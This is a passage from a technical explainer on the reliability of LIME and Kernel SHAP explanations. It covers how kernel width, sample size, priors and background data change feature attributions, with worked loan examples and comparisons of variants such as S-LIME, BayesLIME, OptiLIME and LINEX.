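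They advise using a large width, and they consider the default satisfactory because it is large. Large widths avoid the region where coefficients collapse and signs are most likely to change. But the paper also notes that at large widths the parameter becomes redundant, because every point has a weight close to 1. Following the advice makes explanations more predictable by removing most of their locality. In the loan example, it would consistently give the debt coefficient the wrong sign.

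### Measurements on trained models

In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest trained on the UCI wine dataset, which has 13 numerical columns. They turned binning off and compared explanations of the same instance at three kernel widths. At 0.1, every coefficient was zero. At 0.75 and 100, some coefficients were nonzero, but the two explanations ranked the features differently.

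The zeros arise because the sampled points are too far from the instance to receive meaningful weight. Even for an instance at the average of every column, the closest of 5,000 points would typically lie 1.4 standard deviations away. With the package's kernel and a width of 0.1, that point's weight would be below 10⁻⁴⁰. Gaudel and colleagues plotted the weights for this instance and found nearly all of the weight on the instance itself.

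They also measured R² for two instances across a range of widths. It never exceeded 60% for either instance and didn't always rise as the kernel widened. A user who expects fidelity to improve steadily in one direction could therefore stop at the wrong width.

For complex models, the best width can also differ from one instance to the next. On a deep network that classifies measurements of stars' brightness over time, the fit was best at a width of 0.0001 for one instance, 0.003 for another and 0.02 for a third. For a logistic regression on the same data, a single width suited all three. Kernels this narrow are usable only in S-LIME, the variant that Gaudel and colleagues propose, because LIME itself would return a constant. Still, the result counts against any rule that sets the width from the number of columns alone, which gives every instance in a table the same width.

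Tuning the width doesn't always make LIME's explanations accurate. Gaudel and colleagues chose the width with the highest average R² for each dataset and model, then measured what share of the features used by the model appeared in LIME's explanations. For logistic regressions, whose important features are known, LIME recovered 88% of them on a diabetes dataset but only 52% on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. On COMPAS, the average R² was 0.42 even at the best width.

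Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter on LIME gives a simpler example, in which the black-box model uses a single feature. He fits surrogates to the same instance with three kernel widths, and the feature appears to have a positive effect, a negative effect or none, depending on the width. Interactions can't be the cause, because there is only one feature. The effect changes because the model's curve bends and each surrogate is a straight line fitted to a different stretch of it.

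These studies show that the width matters for real models, but none measures how often a moderate change of width would alter an explanation's top features or signs in a typical application. The wine explanations concern only individual instances. The measurements also support conflicting advice. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a large width, while Gaudel and colleagues favour the width with the best R², because in their tests LIME also found the most relevant features at that width.

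### Misquoted defaults

Garreau and von Luxburg's √(0.75d), noted earlier, is not the only incorrect version of the default width for tables in these papers. For a table with ten columns, the different versions give:

| Source | Stated default | Width for ten columns | Weight of a point matching no bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME documentation | 0.75 × √d | 2.37 | 0.41 |
| Garreau and von Luxburg, later analysis | √(0.75d) | 2.74 | 0.51 |
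| Garreau and von Luxburg, *Explaining the Explainer* | 0.75d | 7.5 | 0.91 |
| Gaudel and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.0001 |

Garreau and von Luxburg's theorems hold for any width, so their errors affect only their statements about the default. The mistake about the default matters more for the wine experiment because, with 13 columns, the package's default would be 2.70, not 0.75. For an instance at the average of every column, a point at a typical distance has a weight of 0.41 at the real default, but only about 0.00001 at a width of 0.75. The change in ranking between widths of 0.75 and 100 therefore shows the difference between a narrow kernel and a very wide one, and doesn't show how much the default explanation would change.

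## Why repeated runs disagree and how many samples are enough

Two runs of LIME on the same instance with the same settings can give different explanations because each run draws new perturbed points. Drawing more points reduces this disagreement, but not the disagreement between explanations made with different kernel widths. A user who sees the bar chart change can't tell whether sampling or kernel width is responsible, and the two problems need different remedies.

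### Sampling error shrinks, the choice of neighbourhood doesn't

As the number of sampled points grows, LIME's coefficients approach those of the best linear fit over the neighbourhood that the sampling scheme and kernel define. Sampling error is the gap between one run's coefficients and these limiting values. It shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of points, so halving it takes four times as many points.

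In the loan model where income and debt interact, the target for the debt coefficient is −0.038 at the default width and +0.042 at a width of 0.5. The next table gives the range that would contain 95% of runs, based on the standard large-sample formula for a weighted regression and ignoring the ridge penalty.

| Perturbed points | Default width (1.30) | Width 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.047 to −0.029 | +0.034 to +0.051 |
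| 5,000 | −0.042 to −0.034 | +0.038 to +0.046 |
| 100,000 | −0.039 to −0.037 | +0.041 to +0.043 |

With 100,000 points, repeated runs at either width agree almost perfectly, but the two widths still give opposite signs.

*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves the square-root rule for images, showing that the number of points that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. It cites near-identical theorems for tables and text. The image theorem doesn't help in choosing a sample size, because its bound contains the factors d⁷ and exp(4/ν²), where d is the number of superpixels and ν the kernel width. For 20 superpixels and a width of 0.25, these two factors alone multiply to about 10³⁷. Tan and colleagues prove a bound for LIME with a factor of 2⁴ᵈ, which is about 10²⁴ for 20 features. Both bounds cover the worst case, and practical methods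 estimate the error from the sample instead.

Many users make their explanations repeatable by fixing the random seed, the number that starts the software's random generator. Every run then draws the same points and returns the same coefficients, but the sampling error remains. If the first run gave −0.042 for debt, every later run will too, although the target is −0.038. The seed also doesn't affect the target, so changing the width to 0.5 still reverses the sign. Checking for sampling error therefore requires several seeds.

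### Measuring disagreement

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two indices, each ranging from 0 to 100. To compute them, the user first runs LIME several times on the same instance.

- The Variables Stability Index (VSI) takes every pair of runs, computes the share of selected features that the two have in common, and averages the shares.
- The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) puts a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient. For each feature it computes the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, then averages over the features.

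Suppose three runs each select three features, with these invented intervals:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Overlapping pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.28 to 0.32 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.30 to 0.34 | 3 of 3 |
| Debt | −0.050 to −0.030 | −0.040 to −0.020 | −0.025 to −0.005 | 2 of 3 |
| Age | −0.01 to 0.01 | Not selected | 0.00 to 0.02 | 1 of 1 |
| Years in work | Not selected | 0.01 to 0.03 | Not selected | No pair |

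Runs 1 and 3 share all three features, and the other two pairs share two of three, so the VSI is (2/3 + 1 + 2/3) / 3, or 78%. The CSI is (1 + 2/3 + 1) / 3, or 89%. The CSI calculation leaves out years in work because only one run selected it, and the published algorithm would divide zero by zero for such a feature.

Visani and colleagues tested the indices on 56,311 loan records from several Italian financial institutions, about 3% of them for bad payers. They explained a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees. With 100 input columns, LIME gave almost all of them similar, low importance, so they kept only the 20 most important. They then ran LIME ten times on one customer, with seven features per explanation. One setting gave consistent explanations and high indices. A bad choice of kernel width and ridge penalty gave a different explanation on each run, and the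 indices detected this. The calculation took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop.

Choosing seven features out of 20 at random would give a VSI of about 35, so 35 is effectively the zero point in this test. The CSI has a bigger weakness, because wide intervals overlap easily. If the intervals are correct, those from two runs will fail to overlap less than 1% of the time, whether LIME draws 500 points or 500,000. A high CSI therefore doesn't mean that the coefficients vary little. When the CSI is low, it mostly shows that the intervals are too narrow for the real scatter, which can happen with a narrow kernel, when a few points hold most of the weight but the interval formula counts all of them.

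Visani and colleagues also warn that a stable explanation may still approximate the model poorly. DLIME, a variant that uses existing training rows instead of random points, gives the same explanation on every run, but they point out that it may be a poor approximation where training rows are scarce.

### Testing whether the ranking would hold

Stabilized-LIME, or *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021), uses the data to set the number of points. It is a different method from the S-LIME of Gaudel and colleagues in the previous section. It focuses on feature selection, where a small change in the sample can swap one feature for another. Lasso adds features one at a time, choosing the one most strongly correlated with the residual, the part of the output that the surrogate doesn't yet explain. S-LIME adds a test to each step.

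1. It draws an initial set of points, 1,000 in the experiments, and begins the selection.
2. At each step it finds the two remaining features with the highest correlations, and the gap between them.
3. It tests whether a fresh sample of the same size would probably put the two in the same order. The gap must exceed Z × √(2v/n), where n is the number of points, v is the estimated variance of the gap for a single point, and Z depends on the confidence level. The 2 is there because both the present sample and the imagined new one contain noise.
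4. If the gap is large enough, S-LIME accepts the feature and goes on. Otherwise it estimates how many points would settle the matter, draws that many and starts the selection again.

The estimate in step 4 is

new n = n × (required Z / observed Z)²

At a 5% error level, the required Z is 1.645. If 1,000 points give an observed Z of 0.8, S-LIME calculates that it needs about 4,200 points, and if they give 0.2, about 68,000. Two features with exactly equal effects would never pass the test, so the user sets a maximum number of points, and S-LIME runs one last time at that maximum without testing.

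Repeated runs can disagree even when the model is linear and has no noise. Zhou and colleagues tested such a model with slopes of 1, 0.75 and 0.7. With 1,000 points, Lasso added the second and third features in the wrong order in about 20% of runs.

The main S-LIME experiments measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of features two runs share divided by the number that appear in either. If two runs each pick three features and share two of them, they score 2/4, or 0.5. The first black-box model was a random forest trained on breast cancer data with 30 columns. Over 50 test cases with 20 runs each, LIME averaged 0.90 for the top feature and 0.80 for the top five, while S-LIME averaged 0.98 and 0.84.

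The second was a neural network that predicts sepsis from hospital records. It takes 25 measurements at 24 points in time, which gives LIME 600 features. LIME's average score was 0.54 for the top feature and 0.34 for the top five, while S-LIME scored at least 0.78 at every list length. More points didn't always solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the breast cancer forest with a support vector machine, S-LIME scored only 0.67 for the top five on the case they tested, even though it could use up to 100,000 points.

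The comparison is uneven because LIME always had 1,000 points, a fifth of its default, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 or 100,000. The results are good evidence that 1,000 points are too few for these models, but they don't show that S-LIME does better than plain LIME with the same number of points. The test's advantage is that it makes extra calls only for instances that need them. Zhou and colleagues write that the same idea works with other methods that add features one at a time, which would include the one LIME's package uses for short explanations.

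S-LIME addresses the order in which features are selected, not the size of their coefficients. The paper lists three sources of uncertainty in LIME: sampling, parameter choice and the black-box model. It addresses only sampling and leaves the other two to the user.

### Intervals for the coefficients

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduces BayesLIME, which attaches an interval to each coefficient. BayesLIME treats the black-box output at each perturbed point as the surrogate's prediction plus a random error with variance σ²/π(z). Here π(z) is the point's kernel weight, so the errors are assumed to be smaller near the instance. BayesLIME then computes a probability distribution for each coefficient, centred on the value LIME would give on the same points. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the probability.

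In an example from Slack and colleagues using the COMPAS data, LIME's bar chart showed a definite ranking with 100 points, but the intervals overlapped, so the most important feature was unclear. With 2,000 points, the intervals were narrow enough to identify "Female" as the most important.

BayesLIME also estimates how many more points an explanation needs. It first fits a small seed sample of S points. For a 95% interval, the number of further points is

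G = 4s² / (π̄ × (W/1.96)²) − S

Here s² is the surrogate's average weighted squared error, π̄ is the average weight, and W is the precision the user wants. If 200 seed points give s² = 0.01 and π̄ = 0.5, the formula gives about 2,900 more points for W = 0.01 and about 12,100 more for W = 0.005.

In the formula, W is the distance from the centre of the interval to its edge, although Slack and colleagues call it the width. A total width of 0.01 therefore requires W = 0.005, which takes four times as many points as W = 0.01. The 4 in the formula assumes that each feature is on half the time, as with image superpixels. With quartile bins, a feature is on a quarter of the time, so the 4 becomes about 5.3 and the total number of points rises by a third.

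To save calls to the model, Slack and colleagues add focused sampling, which picks perturbed points where the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain. They report that it is up to twice as fast as random sampling, and that their explanations are on average 53% more stable than those of LIME and SHAP. BayesLIME and LIME produce the same coefficients when given the same points, so the gain in stability must come from drawing more points or different ones. The intervals give information about stability but don't improve it.

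The intervals can also be too narrow. A black-box model normally returns the same output for the same input, so the "random error" is the part of the model that a linear surrogate can't fit. In the loan model with the interaction, this misfit is more than twice as large at points that match the applicant's debt bin as at points that don't, while the formula assumes the opposite. By the same large-sample calculation as before, repeated runs would scatter about 1.5 times as widely as BayesLIME's formula implies, so an interval labelled 95% would contain the target in only about 80% of runs.

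As the number of sampled points grows without limit, the intervals around the coefficients shrink to zero, but Slack and colleagues prove that the estimated error converges to the bias of the linear surrogate. A large estimated error can therefore warn users that the surrogate fits badly. Like R², though, it measures the fit only within the neighbourhood the user has chosen.

### Adding prior knowledge

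In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) try to stabilise explanations without more model calls. With a 20-second limit, their computer could process only about 100 perturbed points when explaining an image network's prediction. Three runs of that size gave noticeably different explanations of why the network classified a photograph as a Bernese mountain dog.

BayLIME, despite the similar name, is a separate method from BayesLIME. It combines the coefficients from the new points with a prior, a set of coefficients that the user supplies in advance. In the simplest case, with one standardised feature and equal weights, the result is

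coefficient = p × prior + (1 − p) × estimate from the points, with p = λ / (λ + αwn)

In BayLIME, λ sets how many data points the prior counts for, α sets how precisely the linear surrogate fits, w is the kernel weight and n is the number of points. Zhao and colleagues tested λ/α = 200, among other settings. With a kernel weight of 0.5, the prior then contributes two thirds of the estimate at 200 points and 7% at 5,000. If the prior for the debt coefficient were +0.04 and the points gave −0.038, BayLIME would return about +0.014 at 200 points, and the positive sign would come entirely from the prior.

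In 200 repeated runs on the Boston house price data, LIME's feature rankings agreed poorly when each run used fewer than about 200 sampled points. BayLIME improved the agreement when given an informative prior, but with an uninformative prior its results were indistinguishable from LIME's.

Zhao and colleagues also tested robustness to the kernel width. For each of 5,000 random pairs of widths, they explained the same instance at both widths with 1,000 points and divided the change in the explanation by the change in width. The median ratio was clearly lower than LIME's with informative priors and about the same without them.

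This improvement follows almost automatically from the formula, so it may not be progress on the problem that more samples can't solve. The prior stayed fixed while the width varied, so mixing it in was bound to reduce the variation, and a prior made of invented numbers would have reduced it too. A narrower kernel also lowers the weights, which gives the prior a larger share just when the user wants a more local explanation. At 1,000 points and λ/α = 200, lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the prior's share from 29% to 80%.

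The test is weaker still because of how the prior was built. Zhao and colleagues averaged earlier LIME explanations of similar instances, each with its own kernel width. They argue that the prior doesn't depend on the kernel, but that holds only while the earlier explanations stay fixed, since rerunning them with another width would change the prior. So the prior still depends on an arbitrary choice of kernel width. The user must also decide which instances count as similar, and Zhao and colleagues concede that their way of doing so isn't rigorous.

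The case for priors from outside LIME is stronger. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues explained traffic-sign classifiers containing a backdoor, a small planted pattern that makes the network misclassify an image, so the true cause of the error was known. They took the prior from NeuralCleanse, a tool that searches for such patterns, and measured the overlap between the highlighted area and the real pattern, where 1 is a perfect match.

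| Method | Overlap for the BadNet backdoor | Overlap for the TrojanAttack backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralCleanse alone | 0.000 | 0.150 |
| LIME | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| BayLIME | 0.406 | 0.637 |

The gains are modest, but the prior added information even where it missed the pattern completely, because it pointed to an area near the pattern. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad". Repeating the run would not reveal this, since the prior is the same each time.

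### Choosing points to save model calls

*Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) reduces the number of calls by placing the points deliberately. It uses optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics about getting the most information from few measurements. For a given kernel width, the method finds the locations that minimize the joint uncertainty about the coefficients. With one column, these are two locations at equal distances on either side of the instance. The method scatters its points tightly around these locations and adds the instance itself. It turns binning off and doesn't select features.

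Stadler and colleagues tested Green LIME on a curve with a single input, explaining each of 11 instances 100 times with only ten points per explanation. Green LIME had a lower average error than LIME at ten of the 11 instances, with reductions ranging from almost zero to 21%. At the eleventh, on the edge of the data, its error was 35% higher.

The correlations between surrogate and model show a larger difference. With one input, the correlation between a straight line and the model depends only on whether the line slopes up or down. At one instance, the average correlation was 0.39 for LIME and 0.96 for Green LIME, which implies that about 30 of LIME's 100 lines sloped the wrong way. But the experiment used only ten points, far fewer than LIME would normally get, and one input, far fewer than a real table has, so it doesn't establish how many calls the method would save in practice.

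The method also takes the kernel width as given. For the experiment, Stadler and colleagues chose a width for each instance with the procedure from *OptiLIME* (2020), which trades stability against fit. This procedure runs LIME repeatedly, which they admit would be impractical for a model that is expensive to call. At some instances, drawing more points even increased the error of both methods. They attribute this to a badly chosen neighbourhood, where extra points brought the surrogate closer to a poor target.

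Green LIME also changes what LIME estimates. It concentrates its points at a few locations and leaves the space between them almost empty. When the model is curved, the line that best fits those points can differ from the line that best fits LIME's points. The design theory doesn't account for this difference because it assumes that the bias from curvature is negligible.

Calls are especially compute-intensive when the black-box model is a large language model. With Interpreto's 100 perturbed points, the sampling error is about seven times as large as with the original package's 5,000, everything else being equal. A 300-word prompt also has more coefficients than 100 outputs can determine, so the surrogate depends heavily on the ridge penalty or on feature selection. Switching whole sentences on and off instead of single words reduces the number of coefficients but makes the explanation coarser.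 An estimate like BayesLIME's is most valuable here, because the user can learn how many calls a precise answer requires before making them. Knab and colleagues note more generally that stability and efficiency trade off against each other.

### What counts as enough

The number of points needed depends on what the user wants to know. Reliably ranking two features of similar importance can take tens of thousands, while finding the sign of a strong coefficient may need very few. In the loan model with the interaction, ignoring the penalty, about 55 points are enough for a 95% interval around the debt coefficient to exclude zero at the default kernel width. The coefficient is negative, which is the wrong sign for this applicant.

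All these tests and intervals address how far one run may be from its own target, but not the uncertainty about which sampling scheme, kernel or bins should define that target. A user can measure the two separately by changing only the seed and then only the kernel width. With 5,000 points, the debt coefficient varies across seeds within a range of about 0.008. Changing the kernel width from 1.30 to 0.5 moves it by 0.080.

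## Setting the weights by a rule

Rerunning LIME with new seeds can't show whether the kernel width is sensible. In a simulation with a known structure, *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) found that narrower kernels recovered that structure more clearly. With real data, nobody knows the structure in advance, and the paper notes that no criterion for choosing the width is widely accepted.

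Three methods are meant to replace the hand-set width with a rule. OptiLIME searches for the widest kernel at which the explanation still fits the model well enough. LINEX compares several neighbourhoods and keeps only the parts of the explanation that hold across all of them. Kernel SHAP drops the width and derives its weights from axioms about fair division.

### OptiLIME: naming a fit instead of a width

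Visani, Bagli and Chesani built *OptiLIME* on a trade-off between fit and stability. A straight line fits a smooth curve well near the point where it touches the curve and worse farther away, so a wider kernel should lower R². In regression, a slope is easier to estimate when the inputs are more spread out, so a wider kernel should also give steadier coefficients. They tested this on a toy curve with one input and 20 data points. At each point, R² fell and the Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) rose as the kernel widened.

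The argument about fit is sound for smooth models, but the one about stability needs a correction. The textbook formula assumes that the surrogate's misfit stays the same size, but LIME's misfit shrinks with the neighbourhood. For a smooth curve with one input, a large-sample calculation without the ridge penalty shows that the slope varies less between runs as the kernel narrows. The CSI can still fall, because of the flaw in its confidence intervals noted earlier. With three or more columns, as in most tables people want to explain, close points become scarce so fast that narrower kernels do make LIME less stable.

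The search works as follows.

1. The user names an acceptable R², such as 0.9.
2. OptiLIME runs LIME at a number of random widths and records R² at each.
3. It scores each width by how close its R² comes to the target. With a target of 0.9, an R² of 0.95 and an R² of 0.85 both score 0.85.
4. Bayesian optimisation, a search technique for noisy functions, uses the scores so far to pick the next width to try, and repeats this for a set number of rounds.

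If R² always falls as the width grows, the best-scoring width is the widest one that meets the target, and therefore the most stable.

Visani and colleagues applied the method to a gradient boosting model that predicts the risk of death over 20 years from 79 features of 14,407 people. They set the target fit at 0.9, which they call reasonable without arguing for it, and tried 40 kernel widths for each of two people. The search took about two minutes per person on a laptop. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for the 65-year-old and by 0.79 for the 49-year-old. The 49-year-old needed a narrower kernel to reach the same fit, and that explanation was less stable. The two age coefficients therefore average the model over neighbourhoods of different sizes, and the bar charts don't show this.

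### What a target of 0.9 decides

The loan model in which income and debt interact shows how much depends on the target. For this model R² has an exact formula, if LIME draws many points and uses no ridge penalty. Applying OptiLIME's rule gives these results for the applicant with a high income and a large debt:

| Target R² | Width the rule selects | Debt coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.895 | 2.75 | −0.047 |
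| 0.90 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 | +0.056 |

A user who asks for an R² of 0.895 learns that the debt counts against the applicant, and one who asks for 0.95 learns the opposite. R² is easier to interpret than a kernel width, but the user can't tell from it which of these answers the applicant needs.

The first row also shows that OptiLIME's search can have more than one solution. In this model, R² dips to 0.89 at a width near 1.0 and then climbs to just under 0.897 for very wide kernels, so a width of 0.74 gives the same R² of 0.895 as the width in the first row. OptiLIME scores the two widths equally, and the search could return either.

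In other cases no width reaches the target. For the two wine predictions that Gaudel and colleagues examined, R² never passed 0.6. OptiLIME would then return whichever width fits best, and the user would have to notice that it missed the target.

A high R² can also mislead. A surrogate with ten features can fit any 11 points exactly, so a kernel narrow enough to leave only that many points with any weight can produce an R² near 1. LIME's ridge penalty partly hides this by shrinking the coefficients, but Visani and colleagues recommend removing the penalty. They argue that it is meant for noisy data, and LIME's points have no noise because they lie exactly on the model's surface. That seems right, but without the penalty a user needs another way to check how many points determine the fit.

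### LINEX: keeping what several neighbourhoods agree on

*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different problem with LIME, whose explanations can imply that one loan applicant should raise their salary and a nearly identical applicant should lower it. The paper's method, LINEX, is based on an idea from research on training models that keep working in new conditions, where a relationship is trusted only if it holds in several datasets. LINEX creates these datasets, called environments, around the instance.

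1. LINEX perturbs the instance with random noise and records the black-box outputs.
2. It draws two random samples from these points, with replacement. These are the two environments.
3. It gives each environment a linear model. The explanation is the sum of the two models.
4. It refits the two models in turn. Each refit makes the *sum* match the outputs in that model's own environment as well as possible, but no coefficient of a single model may exceed a cap, γ. A separate limit on the total keeps the explanation short.
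5. It stops when the coefficients settle.

The cap γ makes LINEX give a feature zero weight when two environments disagree about the sign of its coefficient. Suppose one environment used LIME's default width on the loan example and the other used a width of 0.5. Separate fits would give debt coefficients of about −0.04 and +0.04. In LINEX, the first model's coefficient starts at −0.04. The second model is fitted so that the two coefficients sum to +0.04, which puts its own at +0.08. The first then moves to −0.12 to bring the sum back to −0.04, the second moves to +0.16, and so on until one is at −γ and the other at +γ, where they sum to zero.

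For income, the separate fits would be +0.26 and +0.34. The coefficient in the model with the +0.34 fit rises to its cap, the other model's coefficient settles at whatever value brings the sum to +0.26, and neither model can then improve its own fit. Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever the features are independent and the limit on the total doesn't bind. If the two environments disagree on a coefficient's sign, LINEX returns zero, and if they agree, it returns the smaller value. With an odd number of environments, it returns the median. The value of γ hardly matters as long as it isn't too small.

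### A class between two others

One of their synthetic examples has a strip of class 1 with class 0 on both sides, so only the horizontal position x affects the output. LIME's coefficient for x was stable deep inside class 0, but near the edges of the strip it changed greatly between kernel widths of 1 and 2.

An invented version shows why. Suppose the probability of class 1 is 1 when x is between 0 and 2 and 0 elsewhere, and the instance is at x = 0. If the weighted points spread around it with a standard deviation of 1, most lie below x = 2, where the only change in the output is the rise at 0, and the slope is +0.34. With a standard deviation of 2, many points lie above x = 2, where the output is 0 again, and the slope is only +0.08. LINEX with these two environments would return +0.08.

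That cautious answer can understate how much a feature matters. The instance sits exactly where a tiny step to the left changes its class, yet the coefficient makes x look unimportant. Dhurandhar and colleagues found the same weakness in six images of clothing that appear to lie near a class boundary. They blanked out the 15% of pixels that each method ranked highest. All six images changed class with the ranking from MeLIME, a version of LIME that draws more realistic points, with sneakers becoming sandals and a dress becoming trousers, but none changed with LINEX's ranking. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe such cases as rare, and across the wider test, blanking out LINEX's pixels changed more predictions than blanking out MeLIME's.

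The value of this caution depends on how the explanation will be used. Someone who will act on it may prefer a coefficient of zero to one whose sign flips a short distance away. But a zero would hide from the loan applicant that paying off debt would lower the output by 0.10.

### How good the evidence for LINEX is

Dhurandhar and colleagues compared LINEX with LIME and related methods on five datasets, using five measures of fit and stability. By their count, LINEX was better in 21 of 40 comparisons and worse in five. On the iris flower data, the average difference between the coefficients of neighbouring instances was 0.319 with LIME and 0.044 with LINEX, while the fit at the instance itself was about the same. LINEX makes no extra calls to the black-box model, but it took about 2.5 times as long to run.

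The drop from 0.319 to 0.044 overstates LINEX's advantage over LIME. Each explanation in the main iris comparison used only ten perturbed points, so LIME's results were bound to be erratic. The score also depends on the size of the coefficients, so halving every coefficient would halve the score without making the explanations more reliable. Agreement in sign is a fairer test, since a coefficient that LINEX sets to zero gets no credit. The improvement on that test was smaller but still clear, from 0.65 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 means that the signs always agree.

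In a trial at a financial institution, fraud experts judged that LINEX's explanations mostly made sense, especially in their signs, for 913 of 1,000 invoices. They checked the explanations against what they knew about fraud, which is useful but doesn't show that the explanations match the model.

The main experiments also provide little evidence about kernel width. Both environments in them are sampled from a single neighbourhood, so they differ only by chance. At LIME's default width, both would give the loan applicant a debt coefficient near −0.04, and LINEX would return a value slightly closer to zero, still with the wrong sign. LINEX guards against a bad width only if the user builds environments of different widths, as in the strip example, and then the user has to choose the widths. For random perturbations, Dhurandhar and colleagues still weight the points with a Gaussian kernel, and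 they report averages over five widths instead of recommending one.

### Kernel SHAP: weights from a theory of fair division

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) describe LIME's kernel, loss and penalty as heuristic choices. They replace all three with the solution to the game theory problem of how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together.

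In one of their examples, three men answer quiz questions and together receive the highest score any of them achieved, in dollars. The first got five right, the second four and the third none, so they receive $5. Each man's Shapley value is the average amount he adds over all the orders in which the three could join. The first man adds $5 if he joins before the second and $1 if he joins after, which averages to $3. The second adds $4 if he joins before the first and nothing if he joins after, which averages to $2. The third always adds nothing. For a black-box model, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for the instance and a base value.

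Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions:

- **Local accuracy.** The base value and the features' shares add up to the model's output for the instance.
- **Missingness.** A feature that is absent from the instance gets a share of zero.
- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its share doesn't fall.

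They then show that a LIME-style regression produces these values if it has no penalty on complexity and gives each subset of features the weight

weight = (M − 1) / (C(M, k) × k × (M − k))

where M is the number of features, k is the number the subset keeps from the instance, and C(M, k) is the number of subsets of that size. With four features the weights are 3/(4 × 1 × 3) = 0.25 for subsets of one, 3/(6 × 2 × 2) = 0.125 for subsets of two, and 3/(4 × 3 × 1) = 0.25 for subsets of three. For the empty and the full subset the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at both ends. Software can build these two constraints into the fit or use a very large number, such as the 10⁶ in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024).

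To evaluate a subset of features, Kernel SHAP keeps the instance's values for those features, fills in the rest from background data (usually a sample of other rows), and averages the model's outputs. It needs no bins, because a feature is on only when it has exactly the instance's value.

### Why these weights don't measure closeness

The next table compares the weights for four features with LIME's for a four-column table at its default width of 1.5.

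| Features kept from the instance | LIME's weight | Kernel SHAP's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | Infinite |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.41 | Infinite |

LIME's weights fall steadily as a point loses features. With four features, Kernel SHAP gives a point that keeps only one as much weight as a point that keeps three, and it treats the point that keeps none as essential. LMU's *Kernel SHAP*, a set of lecture slides, gives the intuition that a feature's effect shows most clearly when the feature is alone or when all the others are present. This is a sensible way to divide credit among features, but it doesn't describe how the model behaves near the instance.

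A user study by Lundberg and Lee illustrates the difference. Participants read about a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. For a patient with both, the Shapley values are +1 for each symptom. LIME with a very narrow kernel and no penalty would give −3 for each, since losing either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5. Lundberg and Lee report that participants' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. But the study asked participants to assign credit for the score, which is what Shapley values are designed to do. Someone who wants to know how the score would change if the cough went away needs LIME's −3 instead.

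Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, describe a model that outputs 2x₂² when x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise, which puts a boundary at x₁ = 0. At x₂ = 2, with both inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, the Shapley value of x₁ is 3.75 whether x₁ is 0.01 or 3, although only the first instance is near the boundary. LIME's tabular version was equally insensitive to this distance in their tests, so switching from LIME's defaults to Kernel SHAP doesn't lose any locality.

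Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalize this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers any method, including SHAP, whose attributions add up as local accuracy requires and treat features separately when the model does. They prove that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, such attributions can't guarantee better than random guessing about whether the output rises or falls when a feature changes slightly. The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, so the theorem doesn't establish how often the attributions would mislead someone about a trained model. They also found failures in experiments on eight datasets. For questions about one small change, they suggest making the change many times and reading the model's output directly.

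### The background data

The axioms determine how to divide the payoff once someone has defined the model's output for each subset of features, but they don't determine what replaces an absent feature. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a subset as the expected output given the features that remain, but Kernel SHAP usually approximates this by assuming that features are independent, which brings back off-distribution points. The user must also supply the background rows. The SHAP documentation suggests using the whole training set for small problems, and a single reference value or a summary made by clustering for larger ones.

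These suggestions can give very different answers. The table below shows Shapley values for the loan applicant whose output is 0.70, assuming that income and debt are unrelated among past applicants.

| Background data | Base value | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past applicants | 0.438 | +0.244 | +0.019 |
| Only applicants with top-quarter incomes | 0.625 | 0 | +0.075 |
| One applicant with a lower income and a smaller debt | 0.400 | +0.300 | 0 |

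Every row satisfies the axioms and adds up to 0.70, apart from rounding. Debt gets a zero in the last row even though it affects the output. It lowers the output by 0.10 if it joins before income and raises it by 0.10 if it joins after, and the two effects cancel.

More computing can't settle which row is right, because changing the background changes the quantity that SHAP estimates (*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026). *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that tables rarely have a neutral reference point, so even choosing between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attributions. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), which proposes a competing method for time series, changed the background ten times for one test case in each of four datasets. Kernel SHAP's explanations changed more than those of any other method compared, though four test cases is a small sample.

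Ghalebikesabi and colleagues make SHAP local by weighting each background row by its closeness to the instance, much as the second row of the table keeps only applicants with similar incomes. Their method, Neighbourhood SHAP, again needs a bandwidth. An infinite bandwidth gives ordinary Kernel SHAP, and one close to zero shrinks every attribution to almost zero. They recommend plotting the attributions over a range of bandwidths, which requires no extra calls to the model because only the weights change. The plot is more informative than any single setting, but the reader must still decide which part of it applies.

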